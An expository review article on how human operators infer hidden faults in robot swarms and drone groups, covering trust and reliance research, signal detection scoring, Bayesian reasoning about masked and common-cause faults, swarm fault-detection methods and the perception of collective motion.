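# How human operators judge whether a group of agents is working when its faults are hidden

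## Operators, groups of agents and faults nobody can see directly

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task on its own while a person watches it, gives it new instructions from time to time and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers developed the idea for single machines and plants, such as pipelines and water works. People now also supervise groups, such as robot swarms that search an area, drones that survey land and teams of AI programs that divide up a piece of work. One person can supervise a whole group only if each member needs little attention, so the person rarely looks closely at any one of them. When a member develops a fault, the person often has to infer that something is wrong from how the whole group behaves. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tried to find out how people make that judgement and how well they can tell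 when they have made it badly.

An operator might watch 20 survey drones that photograph a large stretch of farmland and divide up the ground as they fly. Her screen shows a map with 20 moving dots, and the map turns green wherever a drone has passed. It shows nothing about the drones' condition, such as motor temperature or whether a camera is in focus. If drone 14 has a smeared lens, its photographs are useless, but its dot moves normally and its strips still turn green. If it has a weak motor instead, its dot lags and drifts and may leave a gap in the green. An attentive operator might notice this, though a gust of wind could produce the same pattern.

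The *operator* is the person who supervises the agents and can check on them, redirect them or stop them. An *agent* is a robot or program that acts on its own within limits people set. The 20 drones form a *swarm*, a group of robots that coordinate by local rules without a central controller. Each drone adjusts its course to the drones nearest to it, and these adjustments together produce the survey pattern. A *hidden fault* is a defect in one or more agents that the operator must infer because no display shows it directly. The smeared lens and the weak motor are both hidden faults. The lens also causes a *silent failure*, one that leaves the visible result looking normal. Whether a fault is hidden depends on the display as much as on the defect, since a live focus reading beside each dot would reveal the smeared lens.

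When robots follow local rules, a fault in one can spread to the motion of healthy ones. *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (Pang and Liu, 2020) describes a common control rule under which each robot, at every step, sets its velocity to the average of its own velocity and those of its neighbours. A drone with two neighbours therefore gives each of the three velocities a weight of one third. If one neighbour slides sideways at 3 metres per second while the drone and its other neighbour fly straight, the drone picks up 1 metre per second of sideways drift at the next step and begins to pass that on. The operator may then see a whole corner of the formation bend off course when only one drone is faulty.

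*Degradation* is the loss or malfunction of some share of a group's members, but researchers use the word in more than one way. In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions*, Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues (2021) use it to mean the proportion of robots that a swarm has lost. *Detecting Swarm Degradation* (2023) defines it as robots breaking from the swarm's consensus, meaning that they no longer move with the rest. Under that narrower definition, a drone with a smeared lens has not degraded if it stays in formation, but a healthy drone that swerves around a radio mast may have. People who are good at noticing robots that stop moving with the group may therefore be bad at noticing faulty ones.

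### Belief, confidence, trust and reliance

Halfway through the survey, the operator may believe with, say, 70% confidence that at least one drone is faulty. She also trusts the drones to some degree and is taking some action, even if that is only letting them keep flying. Studies often measure one of these four things (an operator's belief, confidence, trust or action) and draw conclusions about another.

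An operator's decision to intervene can easily differ from what her judgment about faults would suggest. If she is certain that drone 14 is failing, she may still leave the group alone because the other 19 can finish before dark. In their review of this research, the engineers Lee and See cite an experiment in which people kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. An operator who suspects no fault may also call every drone home because she has seen lightning.

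Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". If the operator could inspect every photograph as it came in, or if nobody cared whether the survey succeeded, there would hardly be any need to trust the drones. Other researchers define trust as an intention. Hamdan and colleagues, for instance, start from an older, widely used definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Lee and See prefer to call trust an attitude because of the place attitudes have in a sequence they take from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit.

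*Reliance* comes last in that sequence. It is the operator's act of leaving the agents to work instead of checking or overriding them. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it, because workload, lack of time, the effort of taking over and the operator's confidence in her own skill also affect it. An operator who distrusts the drones may leave them flying for ten minutes because she is on the radio, and to an observer she looks the same as a colleague who trusts them completely. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, point out that observers can see reliance but not trust, and that many of the instruments for measuring trust lack objectivity, reliability and validity.

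An experiment by Hamdan and colleagues shows how much operators' stated trust can differ from their behaviour. Twenty-three people supervised a simulated swarm of 256 robots searching for targets, in six three-minute trials. One minute into each trial, between 5% and 50% of the robots degraded, and the participant could then change the swarm's heading once. After each trial, participants rated how trustworthy the swarm had been and how willing they would be to rely on it. The researchers also measured how long each person waited before intervening, treating a longer wait as a sign of greater reliance. Trustworthiness ratings correlated with stated willingness to rely on the swarm (0.35) but not with waiting times (−0.01).

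This does not show that trust and reliance are unrelated. The sample was small, as the researchers acknowledge, and waiting time is a doubtful measure because a person may wait either because she is content with the swarm or because she has not yet decided where to send it. At every level of degradation, the waiting times varied by more than their average. Still, nobody could have predicted from the ratings alone who would step in early. The experiment also did not test what participants believed about the swarm's condition, since a panel on the screen showed them when degradation had occurred.

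Pang and Liu did ask people what they believed. They showed 50 volunteers videos of six simulated drones, one of which had a degraded motor, and asked whether a fault had occurred, which robots were behaving wrongly, how easy it was to identify them, and how far the volunteers trusted the swarm and particular drones. The average ease rating was 3.75 out of 5 in the first task and 3.99 in the second, where 4 meant "easy". In the first task, 51% of participants picked out the part of the formation that contained the failed drone, and 11% picked out the drone directly. In the second, 41% found it through the odd behaviour of the drones around it and 17% through its own motion. Even if no participant is counted in both figures for a task, about four in ten did not locate the fault, yet the average rating was close to "easy". Pang and Liu describe the 3.75 as points of confidence, but the scale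 ran from "very difficult" to "very easy", and a person can find a task difficult and still be sure of the answer.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See distinguish three grounds for trust. *Performance* is what the automation does now and has done in the past, including how reliably and predictably it has met the operator's goals. *Process* is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. Our operator might trust the drones because the map has been turning green at the expected rate, because she understands their rule for dividing up the ground and thinks it will cope with a windy hillside, or because the manufacturer designed them for crop surveys and she is surveying crops.

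A map of positions and covered area shows her the group's performance but very little of its process. Lee and See describe how people fill this gap by inferring from what a system achieves how it must work inside, and from that what its designers intended. The inference usually succeeds with a sound group, but it fails with the smeared lens because the displayed performance is perfect even though the process behind it has failed. Lee and See note that operators mostly see automation through a display and seldom directly, so how well their trust matches the system's real capabilities depends on what the display contains. Their review opens with an example from a single system, the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. It malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

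Some evidence suggests that faults and output affect different parts of trust. In an experiment with a pasteurization system, summarized by Lee and See, participants rated different grounds for trust separately. The performance rating followed the level of output most closely, while the process rating responded most to whether a fault was present. The experiment used one plant rather than a group of agents, so the result may not carry over. If it does, a study that asks only one general question about trust could obscure the part of trust that a hidden fault would change.

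### Scoring the operator's judgement

Suppose the operator supervises 100 survey missions, and engineers examine every drone afterwards. They find a fault in 20 missions. During the flights, the operator had flagged 20 missions as faulty, and 8 of those were.

| | Operator flagged a fault | Operator raised no flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 8 (hits) | 12 (misses) | 20 |
| No fault | 12 (false alarms) | 68 (correctly passed) | 80 |
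| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Her *hit rate* is the share of faulty missions that she flagged, 8 of 20, or 0.40. Her *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound missions that she flagged, 12 of 80, or 0.15. She gave the right answer on 76 missions, but she would have been right on 80 if she had answered "sound" every time. When faults are rare, an operator can be accurate on most missions without detecting any faults, so an accuracy figure means little unless the share of faulty missions is reported with it.

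*Discrimination* is the ability to tell faulty groups from sound ones, whatever the level of confidence. The usual measure is d' (pronounced "d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory. The theory supposes that every mission leaves the operator with an impression of how odd the map looked. Impressions vary from mission to mission along a bell curve, and missions with a fault look odder on average than missions without one. The distance between the two averages, counted in standard deviations, is d'. It follows from the two rates:

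d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area below it. This gives 0 for 0.50, −0.25 for 0.40 and −1.04 for 0.15. The operator's d' is therefore −0.25 + 1.04, or about 0.78. A d' of zero would mean that she flags faulty and sound missions at the same rate. Under the theory's assumptions, 0.78 means that if she saw one faulty and one sound mission side by side, she would pick the faulty one about 71% of the time. She therefore gets some information about faults from the map, which the comparison of 76% with 80% did not show.

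The theory separates what she can see from how ready she is to speak up. *Response bias* is the amount of oddness that she demands before she raises a flag. One common index, c, is minus half the sum of the two z values. For this operator c is 0.64, and a positive value means a leaning towards "sound". Two other operators with practically the same eye for trouble could produce quite different records:

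| Operator | Faulty missions flagged (of 20) | Sound missions flagged (of 80) | d' | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to flag | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.24 | 80% |
| The operator in the example | 8 | 12 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 76% |
| Quick to flag | 13 | 28 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 65% |

The operator who is quick to flag has the worst accuracy but catches more than three times as many faults as the one who is slow to flag. The better choice for an employer depends on how bad a missed fault is compared with a needless recall, which d' does not measure.

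Even 100 missions give only a rough estimate of d'. With 20 faulty missions, the standard error is about 0.33, so the operator's true d' could plausibly lie between 0.1 and 1.4. Many experiments in this field give each participant far fewer trials. A mission also counts as a hit in the table if she flags it because drone 3 looks slow when drone 14 has the fault, even though she would have recalled the wrong drone.

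*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the judgement is right. Of the 80 missions that the operator did not flag, 68, or 85%, were sound. If her average confidence that those missions were sound was 95%, she was 10 points too confident. Her decision not to flag a mission was also only weak evidence that it was sound, because 80% of all missions were sound.

Calibration and discrimination are separate skills. An operator who says "80% likely to be sound" before every mission, without looking, is perfectly calibrated over the 100 missions but has no discrimination. The operator in the example could correct her overconfidence about the missions she passes by lowering her stated confidence from 95% to 85%, but she would not catch any more faults. To do well on both, she would have to revise her estimate of the chance of a fault as the map changes, which is a problem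 in Bayesian inference.

Lee and See draw a similar distinction for trust. *Calibration* is how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do. *Resolution* is how finely that trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a swarm goes from excellent to hopeless and the operator's trust barely changes, the resolution is poor. *Specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular component or moment. An operator whose trust in the whole swarm is about right may still trust one faulty drone as much as the other 19.

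### From trust ratings to calibrated trust

Most studies record trust on a short scale. Pang and Liu used five labelled levels, from "completely distrust" (1) through "neutral" (3) to "completely trust" (5). The labels put the levels in order but don't fix the distances between them, so a 4 can't be read as roughly an 80% belief that the group is working. The step from "distrust" to "neutral" may be larger or smaller than the step from "trust" to "completely trust", and it may differ from one person to the next. Pang and Liu therefore compared conditions with a test that uses only the order of the ratings, though they also report averages, such as 1.94 for a swarm with the fault left uncorrected and 3.83 for one whose software contained the fault's effects.

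A probability can also be checked against what happens. If the operator gives a 90% chance that all 20 drones are sound, engineers can inspect the drones, and after enough missions they can check whether her 90% forecasts came true nine times in ten. No inspection could show that a trust rating of 4 was correct. Trust also changes for reasons other than the chance or size of a failure. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large fault that stayed constant. This is sensible, because a drone that always flies ten metres to the left of its line is easier to allow for than one that wanders unpredictably by two metres. But it means that a drop in trust cannot be converted into an estimate of how badly the group is performing.

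Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, describe a user's trust as calibrated when it corresponds exactly to a system's objective capabilities and actual performance. A questionnaire measures only the trust. In the experiment by Hamdan and colleagues, average trustworthiness was 3.67 when the swarm lost 5% of its robots and 3.09 when it lost half, a difference too small to rule out chance in a sample of that size. Whether 3.09 is too much trust depends on how many targets the surviving 128 robots can find. They might find nearly as many as 256 would in the same area, which would justify the participants' similar ratings, or they might find very few.

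Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, show one way to get the missing measurement. Thirty people played a game in which they shot down missiles with the help of an aiming agent. Before anyone played, the researchers ran the agents alone on the same task and tuned them until the better ones hit about 70% of targets and the worse ones about 30%. They then collected trust ratings and logged how much each player relied on the agent, so they could compare trust and reliance with a capability measured independently of anyone's opinion. Each player worked with one agent at a time and could watch it aim, so judging it was much easier than judging 20 drones from dots on a map.

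Without such a measurement, researchers have only people's opinions of their own trust. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, each of whom rated an AI system they chose. The more they trusted the system, the more they judged that their trust matched its performance (a standardized coefficient of 0.63). Rehman calls this self-assessed calibration and warns that it may differ from actual calibration. One would expect the same pattern from people who trust a system too much, since part of trusting it too much is believing that its performance justifies that trust.

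Walker and colleagues, writing about drivers and automated cars, argue instead that calibration is in practice something people assess, and that studying this assessment reveals more about how, why and when people use automation than an objective measurement would. This may well be true for explaining a driver's behaviour, because she acts on what she thinks the car can do, but it doesn't help determine whether she is right. One of their examples of poor calibration is a person who distrusts an automated vehicle that drives safely and obeys the law. Somebody must have established that the vehicle drives safely before that distrust can be called poor calibration.

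To do this with the 20 drones, engineers would run the survey many times with nobody supervising and count the usable photographs from each run. In some runs all the drones would be sound, and in others the engineers would have planted a fault, such as a smeared lens or a weak motor. The operator could then watch recordings of the same flights and estimate the probability that each survey would meet its target. The photograph counts would show how accurate her estimates were.

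## What a group's behaviour reveals about a hidden fault

Even a perfect reasoner could not always tell from the operator's map whether the drones are sound. A gust of wind can leave the same gap as a weak motor, and a full green map might come from 20 sound drones or from a group that has lost several. The best anyone can do is work out the probability of a fault from how common faults are and how often faulty and sound groups each produce that map. The operator's own estimate should be judged against that probability.

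### Spare drones hide faults

Suppose each drone independently has a 5% chance of being faulty on any mission. A faulty drone covers no ground, but the others take over its strips, and 15 working drones are enough to finish the field. The operator judges the group only by the finished map.

The chance that all 20 drones are sound is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%, so at least one drone is faulty in 64% of missions. The survey fails only if six or more are faulty at once. The chance of exactly j faulty drones is

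P(j) = C(20, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(20−j)

where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j drones out of 20. Adding up the chances from six to 20 gives 0.03%, or about one mission in 3,000.

Suppose the map comes out completely green. The chance that at least one drone is faulty falls only from 64.15% before the mission to 64.14% afterwards, because a sound group was certain to finish and a group with a fault had a 99.95% chance of finishing. All 21,700 combinations of sound and faulty drones with no more than five faults produce the same map, and only one of those combinations has no faulty drone.

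If an experimenter asked this operator before a mission how sure she was that the group was working, she could correctly answer 99.97%, the chance that the survey will succeed, or 36%, the chance that every drone is sound. Experimenters who don't specify which chance they mean can't judge whether her confidence is too high.

The 0.03% figure also depends on somebody finding and repairing the faulty drones between missions. If nobody does, the group uses up its spare drones while the map looks the same. If three drones are permanently out of action and the other 17 each have the usual 5% risk, the chance of a failed survey is 5%. With five out of action it is 54%, because all 15 remaining drones have to work. An operator who had seen only green maps could not tell which of these risks she faced.

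### A fault that reaches every drone

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that drones fail independently. A *common-cause fault* is one defect, such as a bad software update, that affects many agents at once. Suppose that, on top of the separate faults, there is a 1% chance that such a defect disables all 20 drones. The survey then fails if the common fault strikes, or if it does not strike and six or more drones fail separately:

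0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00033 ≈ 0.0103

The risk of failure has risen about 30-fold, from 0.03% to about 1%. Yet the chance that any particular drone is faulty has risen only from 5% to about 6%, so someone who kept a repair record for each drone might not notice the difference. Adding drones would not lower the risk, which would still be 1% for a group of 40. If a survey does fail, the chance that the common fault caused it is 97%, and the operator then has good reason to doubt every drone in the group.

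The 1% is only an illustration, but even a 0.1% chance would make a failed survey four times as likely as before. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) call robot swarms robust partly because they lack a "common-mode failure point", meaning a central controller whose loss would stop everything. Swarms do lack one, but the robots are identical and run the same program, so they share its defects. Winfield and Nembrini analyse only random hardware faults, and say that design errors are much harder to analyse for a whole swarm. A calculation that assumes independent faults, like the one that gave 0.03%, therefore leaves out what may be the largest risk.

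### From a loose formation to a probability

An operator who watches the flight sees more than the finished map. Suppose engineers have inspected many groups and found that 5% were degraded badly enough to matter. The formation had visibly loosened in 80% of the degraded groups and 10% of the sound ones. The operator now sees her formation loosen.

Out of 1,000 missions, 50 would have a degraded group, and 40 of those would show a loose formation. The other 950 would have a sound group, and 95 of those would also show a loose formation. So 40 of the 135 loose formations, or about 30%, would come from degraded groups. An operator who sees a loose formation needs this figure, rather than the 80% in the inspection record, which is the chance that a degraded group will show a loose formation.

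Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that makes it easy to add further evidence:

odds after the sighting = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often degraded groups produce the sighting than sound groups do, here 80% divided by 10%, or 8. Multiplying the earlier odds of degradation, 1 to 19, by 8 gives 8 to 19, which is again 30%. A second, independent sighting multiplies the odds by 8 once more, giving 64 to 19, or 77%. A formation that stays tight is 20% likely in a degraded group and 90% likely in a sound one, so seeing it lowers the chance of degradation from 5% to about 1%. The finished map in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 0.9995, which is why it barely changed the odds.

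Two sightings are independent only if, among groups in the same condition, those that have loosened once are no more likely than the rest to loosen again. They are not independent if one long gust of wind causes both, because a group that has loosened once is then almost certain to look loose a minute later, whether it is sound or degraded. The likelihood ratio of the second sighting is close to 1, so the probability stays near 30%. In an intermediate case, where a second sighting follows the first in 90% of degraded groups and 60% of sound ones, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises to 39%.

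An operator who watches a loose formation for ten minutes in a steady wind may have only one piece of evidence, however many times she looks. She would learn more by looking again after the wind has dropped. Similarly, drones that follow the averaging rule copy one another's drift, so if five of them veer off course together, she should not count them as five separate signs of trouble.

*Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) describes a method for detecting faults that come and go. It collects data from the robots that a given robot normally depends on and from a set of backup robots. For each backup, it calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the suspect data would be if there were a fault than if there were none. It reports a fault only when the ratio exceeds a threshold for enough of the backups. This protects against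 one odd reading, but if the same disturbance affected all the backups, their agreement would be little better evidence than a single comparison.

### Faults that hold back healthy robots

Some faulty robots do much more damage than the drone in the masking example, which did no work but did not get in the way. Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, ran ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots, as a flock that had to reach an infrared beacon. Each robot could sense whether the beacon's light was falling on it, but not the beacon's direction. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, which made the whole flock drift towards the beacon. The drift needed at least five working robots. To keep the flock together, each robot flashed an infrared signal and turned towards its estimate of the flock's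 centre whenever it had gone 2.5 seconds without having to avoid something.

The researchers made robots fail in two ways. A robot that lost all power stopped flashing and became an obstacle for the others to go round. A robot that lost only its motors stood still but kept flashing, so its neighbours kept turning back towards it. Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the rest of the flock took to get clear, with ten runs for each condition:

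| Failure | Average time to get clear | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No delay (time to pass a failed robot that did not slow the flock) | 328 s | 174 s |
| One robot without power | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two robots without power | 453 s | 172 s |
| One robot without motors | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two robots without motors | 1,279 s | not reported |

Robots that died completely did less harm to the flock than robots that lost only their motors. The flock always got away from two dead robots. When two robots had lost only their motors, the flock broke down completely in four of ten runs, and in the other six up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

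The times also give a rough idea of what an observer could detect. Dividing the difference between the average times by their typical spread gives a measure like d', which is about 0.4 for one robot without power and 1.7 for one without motors. An observer judging only by the delay would barely notice the robot without power but would have a good chance of noticing the one without motors. Both figures overstate what an operator could detect, because they rest on ten runs each and the researchers started the clock at the moment of failure, which an operator would not know.

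Engineers call a system *k-out-of-N* if it works whenever at least k of its N parts work. The drone survey is a 15-out-of-20 system. Bjerknes and Winfield first treated their flock as 5-out-of-10, because five robots were enough to produce the drift. They later raised k to 90% of the flock, because in trials a flock of ten had always recovered when one robot's motors failed, but not when two did. If the drones' faults worked like this, the survey would need 18 sound drones instead of 15, and its chance of failure would rise from 0.03% to 7.5%. A completed map would still lower the chance of a fault only from 64% to 61%, because groups with one or two faults would still finish. The time the group took would be better evidence than whether it finished.

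Adding robots makes this kind of fault worse. A flock's width grows with the square root of the number of robots, and its speed falls by the same factor, so the time it needs to get clear of a failed robot grows in proportion to the number of robots. A bigger flock also has more robots that might fail. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that each robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, and calculated the chance that no more than a tenth of the flock fails in the time needed to get clear. The chance was about 90% for 20 robots but 50% for 40. When they raised the average to 24 hours, a flock of 70 could reach 90%. They concede that the one-tenth limit comes from trials with ten robots and may not hold for larger flocks. Millard (2016), in a doctoral thesis on fault detection, also concludes that adding robots does not solve the problems caused by partly failed ones.

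Whether a fault has any visible effect also depends on the job. Winfield and Nembrini worked out how six kinds of fault would affect five behaviours of a robot swarm that stays together by radio. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one. The serious ones all involved motors or control software in a swarm that had to move somewhere. A robot with dead motors did no harm to a swarm that only had to stay together and keep its radio network going. The analysis is qualitative, and it assumes that only a few robots have failed, conservatively fewer than 5%. But it means that an operator could watch a swarm hold its position perfectly, order it to move, and only then find that one robot is holding it back because of a fault that may have been there for hours.

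Healthy robots mask a fault when they can do the missing work and their rules let them avoid or ignore the faulty robot. They amplify it when their rules keep them responding to that robot as if it were working. *Bugs with Features* (2025) describes this anchoring effect in robots that move as a group, where a slow or stopped robot holds back neighbours that fail to recognize it as faulty. A dead robot also does harm if the others have no room to get past it. *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments* (Aina, Bagheri and Goldman, 2025) points out that one robot's failure in a shared workspace can critically affect the whole group.

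### Gradual wear and sudden failure

When a robot drives onto a rock and gets stuck, an observer can clearly see the change in its behaviour. Most research on swarm faults has used similarly sudden failures, with the experimenter switching off a motor or sensor at a chosen moment. But dust and wear build up slowly, and according to *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), gradual degradation is one of the most common causes of failure.

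O'Keeffe (2024), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, simulated gradual motor wear in wheeled robots that brought resources back to a base. He scored the condition of each motor from 1 (perfect) to 0 (completely worn out), and every second there was a small chance that the score would fall by 0.01. When a motor's score has fallen to 0.75, its wheel turns only about 7% slower, which is not much more than the random variation he added. At 0.5 the wheel has lost half its speed, and at 0.3 it has lost nearly nine tenths. Power consumption, however, already rises by about 30% between 1 and 0.75. These curves are assumptions based on how motors generally behave, but on any similar curve an operator who sees only moving dots would miss the early stage of wear, when a repair is easiest.

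Everyone can agree afterwards which robots failed suddenly and when, but with gradual wear somebody has to choose the point at which a robot counts as faulty. O'Keeffe tried different scores at which to send robots back for repair. A group of ten collected the most resources when they went back at a score between 0.7 and 0.8. If they went back earlier they lost too much working time, and if they waited until 0.3 some could no longer get home. He chose 0.75 as the threshold, but robots at 0.74 and 0.76 behaved too similarly for his detector to separate them reliably. An experiment that classed an operator's answers as hits or false alarms would have the same problem. It would count a warning at 0.76 as a mistake and a warning at 0.60 as a success, though O'Keeffe points out that the earlier warning is more useful.

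Slow wear also affects how to deal with a faulty robot. Shutting it down stops it from anchoring the others, but *Anticipating Degradation* notes that this does not solve the underlying problem when a task needs a minimum number of robots for a long time. In the drone survey, each drone the operator permanently grounds brings the group one closer to the limit of 15.

### How robots detect faults in one another

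Engineers have tried to make robots infer hidden faults from behaviour themselves. O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, write that all previous methods for robot swarms compare what a robot does with what it should be doing. The methods differ in how they decide what that is, and many treat the majority's behaviour as normal.

Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, tested a method of detecting faults from behaviour on 20 simulated e-pucks, one of which was faulty. Each robot watched the neighbours within a metre of it and described each one by six yes-or-no features, such as whether it had moved in the last ten seconds and whether it turned when others were near. Software modelled on the immune system then classed combinations of features that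 many neighbours shared as normal and rare ones as suspicious. The robots voted on whether each neighbour was faulty, and a verdict required more than five votes.

The method worked well for faults that changed how a robot moved. In four tasks where all the robots behaved alike, the swarm's average detection rate was 89% for robots with stopped wheels, or with proximity sensors that were stuck at their maximum or gave random readings. The rate was much lower for two other faults: 55% for robots whose proximity sensors always read zero, and 32% for robots whose sensor for locating other robots gave scrambled readings. When the robots were foraging instead, the rate for scrambled readings fell to 1%.

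Tarapore and colleagues attributed the misses to faulty robots behaving too much like healthy ones. Foraging robots did not use the locating sensor while they searched or returned to the nest, so a broken one did not change their behaviour. In a flock, healthy robots moved out of the way of a neighbour that could not detect them, so there were no collisions to reveal the fault. In a task where robots gathered around a landmark, some landmarks stood close to a wall, and healthy robots there kept moving in and out of range much as the faulty one did. The observers in these tests were other robots at close range, so an operator watching dots on a map is unlikely to do better with the same faults.

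False alarms were rare. When all 20 robots were healthy, the swarm treated them as normal between 97% and 99% of the time, depending on the task. But in two runs it flagged between one and five healthy robots that had wandered for 40 to 120 seconds before they met the flock. These robots were behaving differently from the rest, but not because of a fault. A person who looks for the dot that behaves differently from the others could make the same mistake.

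Comparison with neighbours fails when most of the group has the same fault. If a bad update puts 19 of the 20 drones' cameras out of focus and drone 7 misses the update, drone 7 looks abnormal. O'Keeffe's detector relied partly on such comparisons, and he tested it on groups of ten robots with one to ten wearing out at once. False alarms stayed rare with up to five worn robots. With six or more, the detector treated worn robots as normal for longer because they resembled one another, and it sometimes reported healthy robots as faulty because they had become the outliers. The longer worn robots stay in service, the less reliable the group becomes as a guide to normal behaviour, so the delay makes the problem worse.

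One remedy is to keep a record of what earlier faults looked like. In another test, O'Keeffe suddenly cut the motor scores of some robots by a third. Versions of the detector with such a record identified more of these robots than the version without one. But when most of the group was affected, even these versions accepted most of the degraded robots as normal. Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots*, go further and train a classifier in advance on recordings of robots known to be faulty or sound. Its standard of normal behaviour does not shift when more of the group fails, and they report that it performs well whatever the share of faulty robots. However, it needs examples of faults to learn from, so it might still miss a kind of fault that nobody has recorded.

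In another approach, by Millard, each robot simulates its neighbour's control program and checks whether the neighbour moves as predicted. This does not depend on the majority, and it should catch a motor fault even if every robot has it. But if a bad software update also changes the copy of the program used in the simulation, the robot will predict its neighbour's faulty behaviour and find nothing wrong. To catch such a fault, somebody would have to compare the group with something outside it, for instance by checking whether its photographs are in focus.

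## Detecting faulty robots in a moving swarm

Fault-detection software such as O'Keeffe's uses measurements of every robot. A human operator sees only moving dots on a screen, and cannot follow each one when there are hundreds. The operator has to see the swarm as a whole and then notice which dots do not fit. People are very good at seeing the whole, but they seem to do it by ignoring the dots that do not fit.

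### Seeing a flock in moving dots

Suppose the operator now supervises 200 drones, and ten of them have weak motors. To conclude from her screen that about 5% of the swarm is in trouble, she has to get through four steps:

1. She groups dots that lie close together, so that she sees one flock and perhaps a few loose dots.
2. She forms an impression of the flock's heading and spacing.
3. She notices dots that lag, drift or point the wrong way.
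4. She estimates how many of these stragglers there are compared with the whole swarm.

An error at any step carries over to the next. Grouping can go wrong because a drone's closeness to others is a poor guide to whether it is working. A drone that has stopped responding to its neighbours still looks like part of the flock while it coasts among them. A working flock that splits to pass a radio mast looks for a few seconds like two groups, one of which might have broken away.

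People can recognize a swarm's overall motion even when most of its robots move at random. In *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (2017), Phillip Walker showed 72 people recruited online a series of 20-second videos of 2,048 simulated robots. The robots were gathering at a point, flocking in a common direction or spreading out, but some of them ignored their neighbours and moved at random. The random share started at 50%. It rose halfway to 100% after each correct answer, to 75% and then 87.5%, and fell halfway back towards 50% after each wrong one. The highest share at which viewers still named the behaviour correctly averaged about 85%, which left only about 300 robots producing the pattern. A lucky guess could raise a viewer's score, so the true limit is probably somewhat lower.

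In *Motion perception of biological swarms*, Seiffert, Hayes and colleagues (2015) found a similar tolerance using recordings of 256 schooling fish, each shown as a white dot. Sixteen people memorized a short clip and then had to tell it from another clip while randomly moving dots replaced more and more of the fish. They chose correctly three times out of four when only 7% of the dots, about 18, still followed the fish. They needed 18% of the dots to do as well with scrambled clips, in which each dot kept its own path but started from a randomly shifted position. They had evidently been using the pattern of the whole school, since the individual paths were the same in both kinds of clip.

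Seiffert and colleagues then asked four experienced observers, two of them involved in the research, to judge which way a group of dots was moving. The observers needed 12% of the dots for the fish, 14% for dots on spiral paths with no fixed formation, and 6% for dots that formed a rotating square. If people were especially sensitive to how a swarm's members are arranged, the fish should have been about as easy as the square. The researchers conclude that people perceive a swarm as one overall motion.

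If a flock still looks like a flock when most of its robots have stopped cooperating, an operator who recognizes it learns very little about how many have failed. Walker also included videos in which every robot moved at random. Viewers identified these correctly less often than videos of any of the three real behaviours, sometimes mistaking random movement for organized movement.

Seiffert and colleagues' participants described the school as moving coherently, with some deviant members, but the task did not require them to say how many. The random dots were also much slower than most of the fish, which made them easy to discount. A drone with a weak motor flies nearly as fast as its neighbours, so it is harder to tell apart.

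In Walker's experiment, people who watched the flocking videos for longer before answering could recognize flocking despite more disorder, though viewing time accounted for only about 16% of the differences between them. Walker attributes this link to the time the robots need to agree on a direction. An operator who glances at the screen just after giving a command may therefore see disorder in a swarm that is working properly.

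### Noticing and counting stragglers

Many of Walker's viewers said they deliberately unfocused their eyes, or avoided staring at any one spot, to see the general pattern. This is a sensible way to tell flocking from spreading out, but it keeps an operator from looking closely at single dots, as she must to find a robot with a weak motor.

Memory for single directions may also drift towards the average. In *Self-motion direction estimation from optic flow*, Sun, Ying and Sun (2025) showed people three, five or seven displays, each simulating the view of someone moving in one direction, and then asked them to recall individual directions. The more displays people had seen, the less accurate they were about each direction, and their answers lay close to the average of the set. Their sense of the average did not get worse. The comparison with a swarm is loose, because the displays simulated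 the viewer's own movement and appeared one after another. If it holds, an operator trying to recall drone 14's heading will remember it as closer to the flock's heading than it was.

*Is something amiss?* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2021) suggests that differences in heading are easier to see when robots are close together. A loosening formation is a sign of trouble, but it would also make it harder for the operator to see which robots are pointing the wrong way.

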